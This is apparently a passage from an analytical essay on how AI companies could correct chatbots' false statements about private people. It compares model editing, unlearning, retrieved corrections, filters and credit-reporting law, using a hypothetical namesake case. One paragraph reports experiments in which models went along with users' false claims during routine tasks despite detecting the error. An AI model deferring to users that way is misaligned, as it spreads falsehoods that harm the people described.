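Suppose a model gives Nora's birthplace as Toledo when it should be Dayton. ROME first runs her name through the model after 50 short random texts and averages the resulting keys to get $k_*$. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model complete "Nora Ellwick was born in" with "Dayton". The search includes a penalty for changing how the model completes "Nora Ellwick is a", so that the rest of her description stays roughly the same. The last step writes the new pair into the matrix:

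$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

$C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. The update has "rank one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by a fraction $s(k)$ of the same change:

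$$\hat{W}k = Wk + s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The fraction is 1 for Nora's key and should be close to 0 for an unrelated name.

This formula suggests that the edit would also affect her namesake, and the model would probably say that the other Nora Ellwick was born in Dayton too. Both women have the same name tokens, so their keys differ only through the words that come before the name, and ROME averages over random preceding text so that the edit works in any context. If a question gives a town or profession after the name, the key is the same for both women.

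Meng and colleagues did test whether editing a fact about one person changed what the model said about others, but those people had different names. They edited the model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, then asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan. Their editing method, ROME, left the answer about Millikan unchanged, while two other methods made the model describe him as a medical scientist. Over 7,500 such edits, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one for nearly all of the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, close to the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary further training on the new fact reduced that share to 40.4%.

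These measures can overstate an edit's success, since the new answer can become more probable than the old one without being what the model writes. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "Where was Nora Ellwick born?" does not change the model's list of people born in Toledo. The edited model also made new false claims, such as that Curie was known for the first vaccine.

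ROME also requires a new answer to replace the old one. A wrong birthplace can be replaced with the right one. But if the model generates a false claim that Nora has a fraud conviction, there is no correct crime or court to substitute, because she was never convicted of anything.

### Edited models under realistic questions

For several years, tests of model editing reported near-perfect scores, partly because researchers often fed the model the correct answer's earlier tokens while checking the next one, and ignored anything it wrote beyond the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) dropped both practices in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They edited in the right answers to questions a model had got wrong, then let it respond as it would to a user. On Llama 2, success averaged 38.5% across six editing methods, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

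Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model answered, "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The older tests would have given this answer full marks because they counted only the first two words. Similarly, a model might correctly call Nora an accountant and then mention a conviction.

The results for Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Editor | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded question | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits |
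|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (further training on the answer) | 100% | 56% | 58% | 23% |
| ROME | 99% | 69% | 57% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT (a successor to ROME) | 97% | 65% | 57% | 0% |
| GRACE (stores edits in an added module) | 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| WISE (stores edits in an added module) | 91% | 12% | 14% | 7% |

Newer editors do better but have some of the same weaknesses. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on another version of Llama 3. When the model was fed the correct tokens, AlphaEdit scored 96%, RLEdit 94% and UltraEdit 90%. Without those tokens, the scores were 78%, 73% and 59%, compared with 18% for the unedited model.

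Gu and colleagues then gave each edited model a multiple-choice question with the old and new answers side by side. The models chose the new answer much less often than their earlier scores suggested. One model, for example, answered "DC Universe" to an open question but went back to its original answer, "New Gods", when it had to choose. A person checking Nora's background could easily ask this kind of question, such as "Was she the defendant or an expert witness?" A passage that contradicted the edit could also override it.

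A correction should also change whatever follows from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these further changes "ripple effects". If the footballer Lionel Messi joins a new team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too. A model that no longer states that Nora has a conviction should also stop stating that she served a sentence or lost her accounting licence.

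Current editing methods rarely carry a correction through to its consequences. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, applied a long sequence of edits to Llama 3.1. With AlphaEdit, the strongest method they tested that changes the model's weights, the model got 69% of the edited facts right and 56% of paraphrases, but only 9% of questions about the consequences.

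Edits can also fail in models that write out their reasoning. Ren and colleagues edited a reasoning model from DeepSeek and found that an edit could produce the right next word, but the model would then return to the outdated fact as it reasoned. Sometimes it made up an explanation to reconcile the two. An edit in such a model may have to hold through hundreds of intermediate sentences about the person.

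### Thousands of edits to one model

A company would have to correct statements about many people in the same model. Removal requests to Google give some idea of how many. Under European law, people can ask Google to remove web pages from the results of searches for their names, and Staufer cites an average of 47,000 such requests a month, 84% of them from private individuals.

Most of the editors that Yang and colleagues tested became useless long before that point. After 1,000 edits, made one at a time, the editors' success rate averaged about 10% across three models. FT-M raised that average with a rate of 40%, while the others averaged about 3%. But FT-M also changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions, and the three models kept only 0.4%, 7% and 20% of their old answers.

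Later edits also damage earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in batches of 20, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the others. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that handle images as well as text. With three of the editors it tested, recent edits worked considerably better than early ones. So if Nora complained first, her correction could be among the first to fail, possibly without anyone telling her.

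Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. The vectors inside a model vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the signal in direction $k$, measured over $n$ samples, and an edit moves the vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative distortion is

$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}}$$

A change of 0.01 is negligible where the signal is usually about 10, but it is ten times the signal where the signal is usually about 0.001. If $T$ edits all push in the same direction, the distortion is about $T$ times as large as from one edit. Ren and colleagues found that greater distortion went with lower success for ROME and MEMIT but not for AlphaEdit, so the theory does not explain every editor. They call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

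Some recent editing methods keep working after many more edits. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that several older methods scored close to zero after 8,000 edits in sequence, while its own method kept most of the model's general abilities near their original level after 10,000 and still performed strongly at 20,000. However, a company that made one edit for each request at Google's rate would reach 20,000 in about two weeks. Making several corrections about the same person may be harder. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), which focuses on such edits, reports that its method's overall score on Llama 3.1 fell from 67% after 20 edits to 59% after 40.

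General tests can also miss the damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, then asked it about facts that had not been edited, supplying a correct passage, an outdated one and a misleading one. The unedited model answered 59% of these questions correctly. After a cautious form of further training on the 1,000 facts, it answered 47% correctly, even though its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, did not change. After editing with MEMIT, it answered 45% correctly.

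This was a stress test, since every question came with all three passages. But chatbots increasingly look things up, and a search for Nora could well return a true article and a false one. Corrections made for other people could then make the chatbot more likely to follow the false article about her. Anand also tried five combinations of model and editor, all with published settings. In three of them, the edited model did no better than guessing on MMLU while the measured success of the edits stayed at 100%, so a developer that checked only the edited facts would have missed the damage.

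### Forget sets and retain sets

For unlearning, a developer needs a "forget set" of text whose influence it wants to remove and a "retain set" of text it wants to keep. A simple method trains the model to make the first improbable and the second probable. If $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the negative log-likelihood of text $x$ under weights $\theta$, the same measure of improbability that WikiMem uses, the objective is

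$$\min_\theta \;\; -\lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\!\left[\ell_\theta(x)\right]}_{\text{forget set}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\!\left[\ell_\theta(x)\right]}_{\text{retain set}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to forget. The method that uses the forget term alone is called gradient ascent. Text can always become more improbable, so this term never reaches a natural stopping point, and training that goes on too long ruins the model. Other methods treat the forget set as examples of bad answers, or disrupt the model's internal vectors when it processes that text.

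To test whether unlearning works, researchers need to know exactly what the model learned and from where. For the TOFU benchmark, Maini and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on this material. The task was then to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors from a model so that it resembled one that had never been trained on them.

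They also checked for facts that a model no longer stated but still rated as more probable than wrong answers. Their "truth ratio" divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, after adjusting for length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one has 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, so the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability. None of the four methods they tried in 2024 worked well. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that removing 2 authors was fairly easy, but that two common methods quickly degraded the model when used to remove 10 or 20.

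Methods have improved since, but indirect questions often reveal what direct ones do not. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), Qian, Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on three models. On Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, one of them, PALU, reduced correct answers about the removed facts by 80% when the questions were direct. When the questions required reasoning backwards from a false consequence, accuracy rose by about 1%. Older methods had similar gaps. One reduced Llama 3.1's correct answers by 72% for direct questions and 27% for those that required backwards reasoning.

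After unlearning, a model might therefore decline to say whether Nora has a conviction but still answer "no" when someone asks whether she would pass a criminal record check.

How often a fact appeared in training also affects how well a model unlearns it. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes an experiment with a small model that had learned people's employers. Unlearning pushed its accuracy on direct questions below 20% for both common and rare facts. In biographies, though, its accuracy was still about 20 percentage points higher for common facts than for rare ones. This suggests that a false claim about a private person that appeared in one article may be easier to remove than one that was widely reported.

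Unlearning can also affect people who merely resemble the target. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that removing the fact that Paris is the capital of France disrupts other facts of a similar form, because the model processes them with much the same internal vectors. Removing other authors similarly changed what a model said about the invented author Jaime Vasquez. The original model called him a true-crime writer. After one common unlearning method, it described his books only as having "engaging narratives" in various literary forms, and after another, it said he wrote fiction. None of these tests includes two people with the same name, who would have even more in common.

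### Whether removed facts return

Companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but can accidentally reverse unlearning. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. With 4 bits, each weight in the compressed model can take 16 possible values. If these are 0.1 apart, the old and new weights may round to the same number. With 8 bits there are 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the two weights round to different numbers.

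*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that 4-bit compression undid much of the unlearning in Llama 2, while 8-bit compression usually left the results close to the original. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also found that 4-bit compression generally weakened unlearning more than 8-bit compression did.

Newer methods reduce the return of removed information after compression, though not completely. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) lowered a model's score for knowledge of removed news articles to about 19 out of 100, but 4-bit compression raised it to 29. For removed books, the score fell slightly further after compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports another method that consistently reduces the return of removed facts.

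Dorna and colleagues found no clear tendency for removed answers to return after compression when they tested a smaller Llama model on TOFU. Further training was a bigger problem. When they retrained unlearned models on the removed facts, many learned them faster than a model that had never seen them, which suggests that some of the information was still in the weights. Other experiments have recovered removed facts by training on related text that did not contain them. A correction that worked on the day of the complaint might therefore fail after a routine update. A chatbot's developer controls both compression and further training, so it could repeat its tests after each change.

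### A falsehood that was never in the training data

Unlearning is meant to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text. This is a sensible goal if a chatbot repeats a false article about Nora. But if the chatbot made up her conviction, there is no such text to unlearn, and even perfect unlearning would leave a model that can make it up again.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) gives an example of what a model may write about someone it has no information on. The researchers asked about the gender identity of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one of TOFU's invented authors. Their gold-standard model, which unlearning methods should imitate, replied that her name was a term for identifying a person's gender. By the usual standard this reply is a success, because the model has no information about her. After unlearning, a chatbot could reply this way about a real person and be just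 as wrong as it was before.

A developer could instead build a forget set from the chatbot's own false answers and train the model to avoid them. But making one continuation less likely makes others more likely. Suppose the next word after "Nora Ellwick is an accountant known for her" is "work" with a probability of 80%, "conviction" with 12% and "arrest" with 8%. If training eliminates "conviction" and leaves the other words' scores unchanged, "work" rises to 91% and "arrest" to 9%. The developer would have to suppress the related false claims too, including ones the chatbot has not yet produced.

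Unlearning can also create new errors about real people. *RWKU* (2024), a benchmark based on famous people, compared several unlearning methods on Llama 3. Three of them tended to replace the removed fact with a wrong one. After one of these, the model gave the investor Warren Buffett's birth year as 1920 instead of 1930. Two other methods usually made the model decline to answer, one by training it on refusals and the other by instructing it to act as if it did not know the person.

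When a chatbot has invented a claim about Nora, a refusal to answer is much closer to what she needs. The chatbot also stops giving true information about her, so the refusal isn't a correction, but she may well prefer it to a new falsehood.

### Corrections the model reads

A company can also write a short correction, keep it outside the model, and add it to the model's input when someone asks about Nora. This requires software that selects the relevant corrections, which is a form of retrieval. If the company instead put every correction into the standing instructions that the model receives with each question, those instructions would soon become too long.

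Ren and colleagues included a simple system of this kind in their comparison, and it beat every editor that changed the weights. These are their results for the DeepSeek reasoning model, which got only 3% of the facts right before any correction:

| Method | After a single correction | After the full sequence of corrections | Implied facts, after the full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 36% | 1% | 0% |
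| AlphaEdit | 43% | 46% | 8% |
| Retrieved correction | 85% | 90% | 45% |

The model mostly followed the supplied text even when it conflicted with what the model had learned. Adding more corrections did no harm, because each one was stored separately and retrieved only for relevant questions. But about one correction in ten failed, and the model missed more than half of the facts that the corrections implied. Retrieval also made each answer slower.

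The task was easier than correcting a statement on the open web, because the stored texts were the corrections themselves. Anand's unedited model, which had to choose between correct, outdated and misleading passages, was right only 59% of the time. A company would probably get better results if it marked its own correction as authoritative and kept the disputed article out of the search, but neither experiment tested this. Retrieval also doesn't help when the chatbot answers without looking anything up.

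Correct information may not be enough when the user makes the false claim. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, routine tasks suppressed between 19% and 90% of corrections, depending on the model. Measurements inside one model suggest that it still detected the error. It assigned the false words about the same low probability with and without the task (correlation 0.96), but the task led it to comply. Adding a vector to that model's internal calculations while it wrote, without changing its weights, raised corrections from 0% to 58%. An explicit instruction to check claims about named people might also help, though it would compete with the user's instructions.

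A written correction has an advantage for people who share a name, because it can include details that tell them apart. For example, it can state that Nora Ellwick, the forensic accountant in Dayton, testified as an expert and is not the woman convicted of fraud. The model may still apply the correction to the wrong person. Staufer's finding that extra details lowered models' scores on facts about a person is a reason for caution, though he tested what models had memorised, not how they used a retrieved text.

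### What filters block

An output filter is quick to install and does not depend on how the model behaves. But it leaves the false association in the weights, as Staufer points out, and may miss some answers that reveal it. Dorna and colleagues write that detecting sensitive questions as they arrive becomes impractical as the number of requests grows.

The filters that stopped ChatGPT from writing names such as "Brian Hood" affected everyone who shared the name. Shared names are common even among well-known people. *Namesakes* (2021), a collection of ambiguous names from Wikipedia and news articles, notes that Wikipedia has more than 20 entries under "Michael Jackson". Some other names have hundreds. These counts leave out everyone without an entry.

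No one has published how often ChatGPT's name filters wrongly block answers, but an example shows how high the rate could be. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about "Nora Ellwick", and 900 of them mean the woman who really committed fraud. Of the 100 who mean the accountant, 10 would get the false claim. A name filter would block all 1,000 answers to stop those 10, so 99% of its blocks would be mistakes.

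A more precise filter could check each answer and block it only if it mentions a conviction. This would work well if the chatbot had invented the claim and no Nora Ellwick had ever been tried. But in the example, it would still block most of the answers about the convicted woman, which are true. To avoid this, the filter would have to work out which woman each answer describes, and the chatbot made the false claim because it confused the two. People who share a name with a criminal are therefore among the hardest to protect with a filter, even though they are especially likely to need one.

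### The four methods compared

An outsider can test a chatbot's answers but usually can't see how the company changed them. If Nora asks the same questions many times before and after a correction, she can estimate how much less often the chatbot makes the false claim, but she can't tell whether the claim is gone from the model's weights. Maini and colleagues cite a proof that, in some circumstances, an auditor could not confirm unlearning even with a record of the whole training process.

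People who have a copy of a model's weights can sometimes tell that someone has edited it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one update leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal the edited layer. But the only way to find out whether the edit worked is to question the model repeatedly.

The table groups filters, instructions and retrieved corrections as measures outside the weights. Its entries on cost and speed are relative, because the experiments used much smaller models than those behind the leading chatbots.

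| | Retraining on changed data | Model editing | Unlearning | Measures outside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high for one request, low if the developer is training a new model anyway | Low per edit, but the developer must test for wider damage | Between an edit and retraining | Low per correction, though retrieval slows answers |
| Speed | Slow: the person waits for the next model | Fast, apart from the tests | Slower than an edit, faster than retraining | Almost immediate |
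| Persistence across model versions | Lasts if the developer keeps the change in its data, but a new model may invent the claim again | Usually lost when a new model replaces the edited one | Usually lost with a new model, and compression or further training may undo it sooner | Lasts as long as the company keeps the measure in place; retrieval also needs the chatbot to look things up |
| Effect on namesakes | Probably small, if the developer removes only documents about the right person | Probably changes answers about both people | Can blur facts about similar people; untested on people with the same name | A name filter blocks everyone with the name, while a written correction can tell them apart |
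| What an outsider can verify | Answers only, unless the developer opens its training data | Answers, and traces of some edits if the weights are public | Answers, which may hide information still in the weights | Answers, visible blocks, and the correction itself if the chatbot cites it |

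## Where the comparison with credit reporting holds and where it fails

James Andrews, who teaches business administration at Ohlone College in California, argued in The Regulatory Review in December 2025 that AI companies are repeating the history of the credit bureaus. *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* starts with Google's defences against Robby Starbuck. Google argued that it had not published the false statements because users had triggered them, that Starbuck could not name anyone who had relied on them, and that it had warned people about errors.

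Before 1970, according to Andrews, credit bureaus defended themselves the way AI companies do now. They called themselves passive compilers, denied publishing anything, and said they could not verify their sources. Courts usually sided with them. Congress then passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which replaced proof of malice with duties of accuracy and reinvestigation. Andrews wants a similar law for AI that would put the duty on whoever can check a statement, and on the AI company if nobody else can.

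So far Google has done worse in court than the bureaus did, since the judge has let Starbuck's case proceed. But Andrews's larger claim is about what should replace such lawsuits, and that depends on how similar the two industries are.

### The bureaus before 1970

Andrews is right about who usually won, but the bureaus' main legal argument was different from Google's. Ullman's *Liability of Credit Bureaus after the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1971) reviewed the old cases just after the Act took effect. Bureaus relied on a rule called conditional privilege, which protects people who pass on damaging information in good faith to someone with a legitimate interest in it. An employer giving a reference is a typical example. A bureau using this defence did not need to deny publishing the report, and Ullman mentions no bureau that denied it.

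The person suing then had to prove malice, which was nearly impossible when the company had never met them. One federal appeals court said in 1902 that in a bureau's ordinary business "there is no such thing as malice in the transaction". Ullman adds that a bureau could explain away its occasional errors as statistically inevitable. This is the closest parallel with Google, which calls its false statements hallucinations and, in Andrews's reading, treats them as an unavoidable property of the system.

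Conditional privilege would suit a chatbot less well than it suited a credit bureau. The privilege covered reports to people with a reason to ask, and a bureau could lose it by spreading a report more widely. A chatbot will answer a curious neighbour as well as an employer.

Courts justified the privilege partly by saying that bureaus could not operate without it. Evidence from Britain suggests that they could. Commercial bureaus there had operated without the privilege since 1908, and the head of a large British bureau told Ullman that they had grown healthily and faced few lawsuits. Georgia provides weaker evidence. Its courts had held bureaus liable for ordinary carelessness since 1886, and the largest bureau in the country, Retail Credit Company (now Equifax), grew in Atlanta. But the company had files on about 45 million people and Georgia had fewer than 5 million residents, so most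 of its reports concerned people elsewhere.

### When furnishers acquired their duties

Andrews also argues that responsibility moved over time from the bureaus to the furnishers that supplied the information. He writes that the 1996 amendments required furnishers to investigate disputes, pass on corrections and keep written procedures for ensuring accuracy.

The first two duties do date from 1996. That year, Congress also extended liability for careless violations from bureaus and users of reports to "any person", according to Legislative Intent Service's *Title 15, United States Code Section 1681o* (2013). But the written procedures came much later. In 2003, Congress ordered regulators to write rules on furnishers' accuracy, which took effect on 1 July 2010, according to the FTC. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Furnisher Requirements Under the FACT Act ‘Accuracy and Integrity’ Implementing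 Regulations* confirms that these rules required written policies. Regulators could not have required them in 1996, because that year's law prohibited agencies from issuing any regulations under the FCRA, as D’Amours, then chair of the federal regulator of credit unions, explained in a letter to credit unions.

The correct dates support Andrews's point that duties on the bureaus alone were not enough. They also show that the law changed slowly, since forty years passed between the first accuracy duty and the first written procedures for the companies supplying the data.

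He probably also overstates the law's early effects when he writes that it quickly displaced unverifiable gossip from neighbours and employers. *Statute Law and Common Law* (Blair and Maurer, 1984) was still describing reports based on interviews with neighbours about people's drinking habits and sexual preferences. It also described the FTC's long case against Equifax for rewarding investigators who found negative information. In 1980 the FTC ordered Equifax to stop pressuring investigators, but an appeals court set part of the order aside because the evidence did not show an unreasonable risk of inaccuracy.

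### Why the market did not correct the errors

Blair and Maurer also explain why bureaus had little commercial reason to protect the people they described, and this part of the comparison holds well. If a report makes a bad borrower look good, the lender notices when the borrower defaults. If it makes a good borrower look bad, the lender turns them away and never learns that the loan would have been safe. Bureaus that make too many mistakes of the first kind lose customers, but the lenders who pay for the reports rarely notice the second kind. Blair and Maurer compare the person described to an innocent bystander in an accident.

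An employer who asks a chatbot about Nora Ellwick is in the lender's position. If the chatbot falsely reports a fraud conviction and the employer hires someone else, the employer has no reason to complain about the chatbot. AI companies want their products to be accurate, but customers will mostly push for fixes to the errors they notice.

Lawsuits may not make up for this. Blair and Maurer point out that a company expecting many similar cases can settle the ones it might lose and fight the ones it should win, so that precedents increasingly favour it. The person suing usually cares only about their own case. Meta settled with Starbuck, while OpenAI took Mark Walters's very weak claim to judgment. These two cases fit the pattern but are too few to establish a strategy. The same theory is also a reason to be wary of legislation, since an organised industry can influence a legislature too.

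### What the bureaus received in return

Andrews does not mention that the FCRA protects the bureaus from most defamation suits. The 1970 law made them show people what was in their files, which could have supplied evidence for thousands of lawsuits, so Congress limited these suits. Under the United States Code's *Conditions and form of disclosure to consumers* (2024), people cannot sue a bureau, a furnisher or a user of a report for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence on the basis of what the FCRA's disclosures reveal to them. They can still sue for violations of the FCRA, or if someone supplied false information with malice or a wilful intent to injure them. In 1996 Congress extended the protection to information that a lender or employer discloses to a person it has turned down.

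Lawyers have disagreed about how far the FCRA's protection against defamation claims extends. Ullman thought state law still applied to the report a bureau sends to its customer. Thirteen years later, Blair and Maurer wrote that the FCRA had effectively barred the old defamation claim. Companies do invoke the protection. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (2001), two defendants argued that a woman's defamation claims failed because she had not shown malice.

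Furnishers gained further protection in 1996, when Congress barred states from regulating matters covered by furnishers' new federal duties. Conrad (2006), in *Preemption Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, found that federal trial courts disagreed about what rights people still had under state law. Some courts threw out every state claim against a furnisher. Others blocked only claims about what the furnisher did after learning of the possible error. Under the second approach, a lender that ignored a warning was safer from a state lawsuit than one that had never received a warning.

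Most people gave up little in the 1970 bargain, because in most states they already had to prove malice. Nora would lose more today if a law for AI copied the FCRA's shield. No court is known to have given chatbots the bureaus' old privilege, so as a private person she can usually sue for defamation if the company was careless, and such a law would take that claim away. Public figures such as Starbuck and Keene would lose less, since they already have to prove actual malice.

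For most people, a free right to dispute is still worth more than a lawsuit they could never afford. But they would depend on regulators to make that right work, and the credit bureaus' record suggests that relying on regulators is a considerable risk.

AI companies not covered by the FCRA currently have neither its duties nor its immunity. The National Consumer Law Center likewise says that data companies give up this immunity when they arrange their business to avoid the law.

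### The seven parts of a credit dispute

In 1969 a Senate committee listed the problems that the FCRA was supposed to solve. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 1971 note in the *Duke Law Journal*, summarises them. The first three were that people could not know a report was hurting them, could not see their file even if they knew which bureau held it, and had trouble getting mistakes corrected. People whom a chatbot describes falsely face the same three problems.

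The FCRA's solutions, however, depend on the statement being stored as an entry. Darapaneni and colleagues describe the traditional object of data governance as "a record with an owner, a location and a lifecycle". Whether an AI system has such a record depends on where its statement comes from. The source may be the model's weights (learned knowledge), a document the system looked up (retrieved text), or an entry about a person that the system or the company using it has saved (a stored profile). A recruitment product that keeps notes on each applicant has stored profiles, and so does a chatbot that saves what a user told it about a colleague.

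| A credit dispute relies on | Stored profile | Retrieved text | Learned knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file to inspect | Yes | In part: the cited page, but not everything a search might find | No, only samples of answers |
| A discrete item to dispute | Yes | Yes, a passage on a page | No, a claim that appears in some share of answers |
| A furnisher to ask | Yes, if the company recorded its source | Yes, the publisher, though it may have no duty to reply | Rarely, and never for an invented claim |
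| A record to check against | Often | Often | Often |
| Deletion | Yes | From the system's searches, yes; from the web, only by the publisher | No dependable method for one claim |
| Passing corrections on | Yes, if the company knows who received the profile | A corrected page reaches later searches, but not past readers | Hard, especially for downloaded models |
| A notice that the person was harmed | Only if a law such as the FCRA covers the decision | The same | The same |

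The fourth row is the same for all three because it concerns the world outside the system. A court record can show whether Nora has a conviction, wherever the chatbot got the idea. This makes the claim easier to check than many credit disputes, in which the only evidence is the lender's own account of what someone owes. Outside records help less with vague claims, such as that she has "a controversial reputation".

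The last row also has little to do with the technology. In credit reporting, the lender or employer has to give notice, but the notice comes late. Ullman complained in 1971 that people would often learn of a bad report only after someone had acted on it, so each of them "must suffer one bite". Most people whom a chatbot describes falsely don't get even a late notice.

A stored profile is similar enough to a credit file that the dispute procedure could apply almost unchanged. The main complication is that a system may save something it made up. If a recruitment tool queries a model about Nora and stores the answer, an invented criminal conviction becomes an ordinary entry. The entry and the model then have to be corrected separately, because the model could produce the claim again even after the entry is deleted.

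### Retrieved text

The credit model fits a chatbot's statements about a person best when they are based on retrieved text. If a chatbot cites a news article that wrongly names Nora as the defendant in a trial, she can identify the false sentence and send the publisher the court record. If the publisher refuses to correct the article, the AI company can still exclude the page from its own searches, much as a bureau can delete an item that a furnisher insists is accurate.

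A publisher is only partly like a furnisher, because the FCRA does not require it to investigate disputes. It may never have agreed to supply anything to the chatbot, and may not know that the chatbot uses its articles. Andrews thinks only a small part of AI data comes from real equivalents of furnishers, namely licensed news archives, academic publishers and medical databases, which keep records and can check them. An AI company could write a duty to answer disputes into its contracts with these suppliers, but it has no contract with the owner of an abandoned blog.

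The page may also be right and the chatbot wrong, as Keene says happened with the Wikipedia article that Google cited. Asking the publisher to check its page would not correct the chatbot's answer, just as asking a lender to confirm a real debt does not fix a mixed file. So when a chatbot's answer draws on a retrieved page, someone has to compare the two before deciding who should fix the error.

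### Invented claims

Most of the credit dispute procedure can't be applied to a claim that an AI system invented, because there is no source to check. Andrews acknowledges that the accusations against Starbuck had no verifiable source. He groups them with scraped web text, which has no accountable owner, and proposes a provenance framework in which companies could trace data from its origin to the output.

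Better provenance would help when a model repeats a false document, but not when it invents something. A model trained only on licensed and carefully checked articles could still turn accurate, traceable reports of Nora's testimony at fraud trials into a false claim that she was convicted. Andrews's fallback rule is therefore more useful for invented claims than his rules about tracing. It makes the company that aggregates the information responsible when there is no accountable source.

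Under the FCRA's rule on unverifiable items, an invented conviction would have to be removed because nobody can verify it. Nora would not need to prove that she has never been convicted anywhere.

A credit bureau can delete an item from every later report, but an AI company may only be able to make a claim rarer. If 1,000 people ask about Nora in a year and a correction cuts the false-statement rate from 5% to 0.5%, the expected number of false answers falls from 50 to 5. A law modelled on the FCRA would have to settle whether a large reduction short of deletion is enough.

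### Whether weights contain personal data

The GDPR gives people rights over their personal data, so the same technical difference has led to a legal argument in Europe about whether a model's weights contain any. Hamburg's data protection regulator concluded in a July 2024 discussion paper that they do not. *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* (Christakis, 2024) sets out the regulator's reasoning.

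The Hamburg regulator argued that training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships, which no longer refer to particular people. On this view, a model's answer is newly generated, not copied from a stored entry. Researchers have extracted personal data from models, but the regulator did not think this changed its conclusion. It read EU case law as treating data as personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, and most users could not extract the data this way.

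The regulator concluded that simply storing a model is not "processing" under the GDPR, and that nobody can demand access to the weights or have them corrected. But it also held that people can demand access to an AI system's inputs and outputs, and can demand that they be corrected or erased. Some critics warned that the regulator's view would leave people without a remedy for false answers. Christakis replies that these critics overlook the paper's statements about outputs.

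An objection that is harder to answer is that a model must in some sense contain a politician's date of birth if it reliably gives the date without being given a document. Ordinary users can get the date by asking, with no special attack. Christakis himself concludes that not all language models are inherently free of personal data, and that training choices affect how much anyone can extract. The French regulator and the joint body of German regulators also preferred to judge each case separately.

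The European Data Protection Board took the same approach in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. It rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant. That would be difficult for a model that can reproduce facts about named people.

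The Board's view is more convincing for facts that a model has memorised than for claims it has invented, because the Board's test concerns data about people that went into training, and Nora's conviction was never in that data. Hamburg and the Board agree that the GDPR covers a false statement about a person once a chatbot produces it, which gives someone in Nora's position a stronger argument.

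Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, did not address the question of weights. In provisional guidance from April 2024, it tied the required accuracy to the system's purpose, according to Christakis's shorter article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A tool for writing fiction can be less accurate than one that people use to look up facts. That is sensible, but people often use the same chatbot for both.

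The dispute affects what remedies people can get. noyb asked that OpenAI retrain its model after the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. On Hamburg's view, a regulator could order OpenAI to stop the output, but Holmen would have no right to a change in the weights. Christakis prefers this approach because constant retraining would be expensive and might not work, and the experiments on model editing partly support him. But stopping outputs protects people only where a company controls what the model produces.

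The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would count as personal data for a company only if that company could reasonably identify the person. If sensitive data, such as health information, remained in a model and removing them took disproportionate effort, the developer would have to keep them out of the model's outputs instead. This rule is close to Hamburg's emphasis on outputs. The proposal did not rewrite the right to rectification, and its rule on sensitive data would not help Nora, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions separately.

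### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. People then compress the models, train them further, build them into products and share the results under new names. If the original model produces a false claim about Nora, many of these copies may produce it too.

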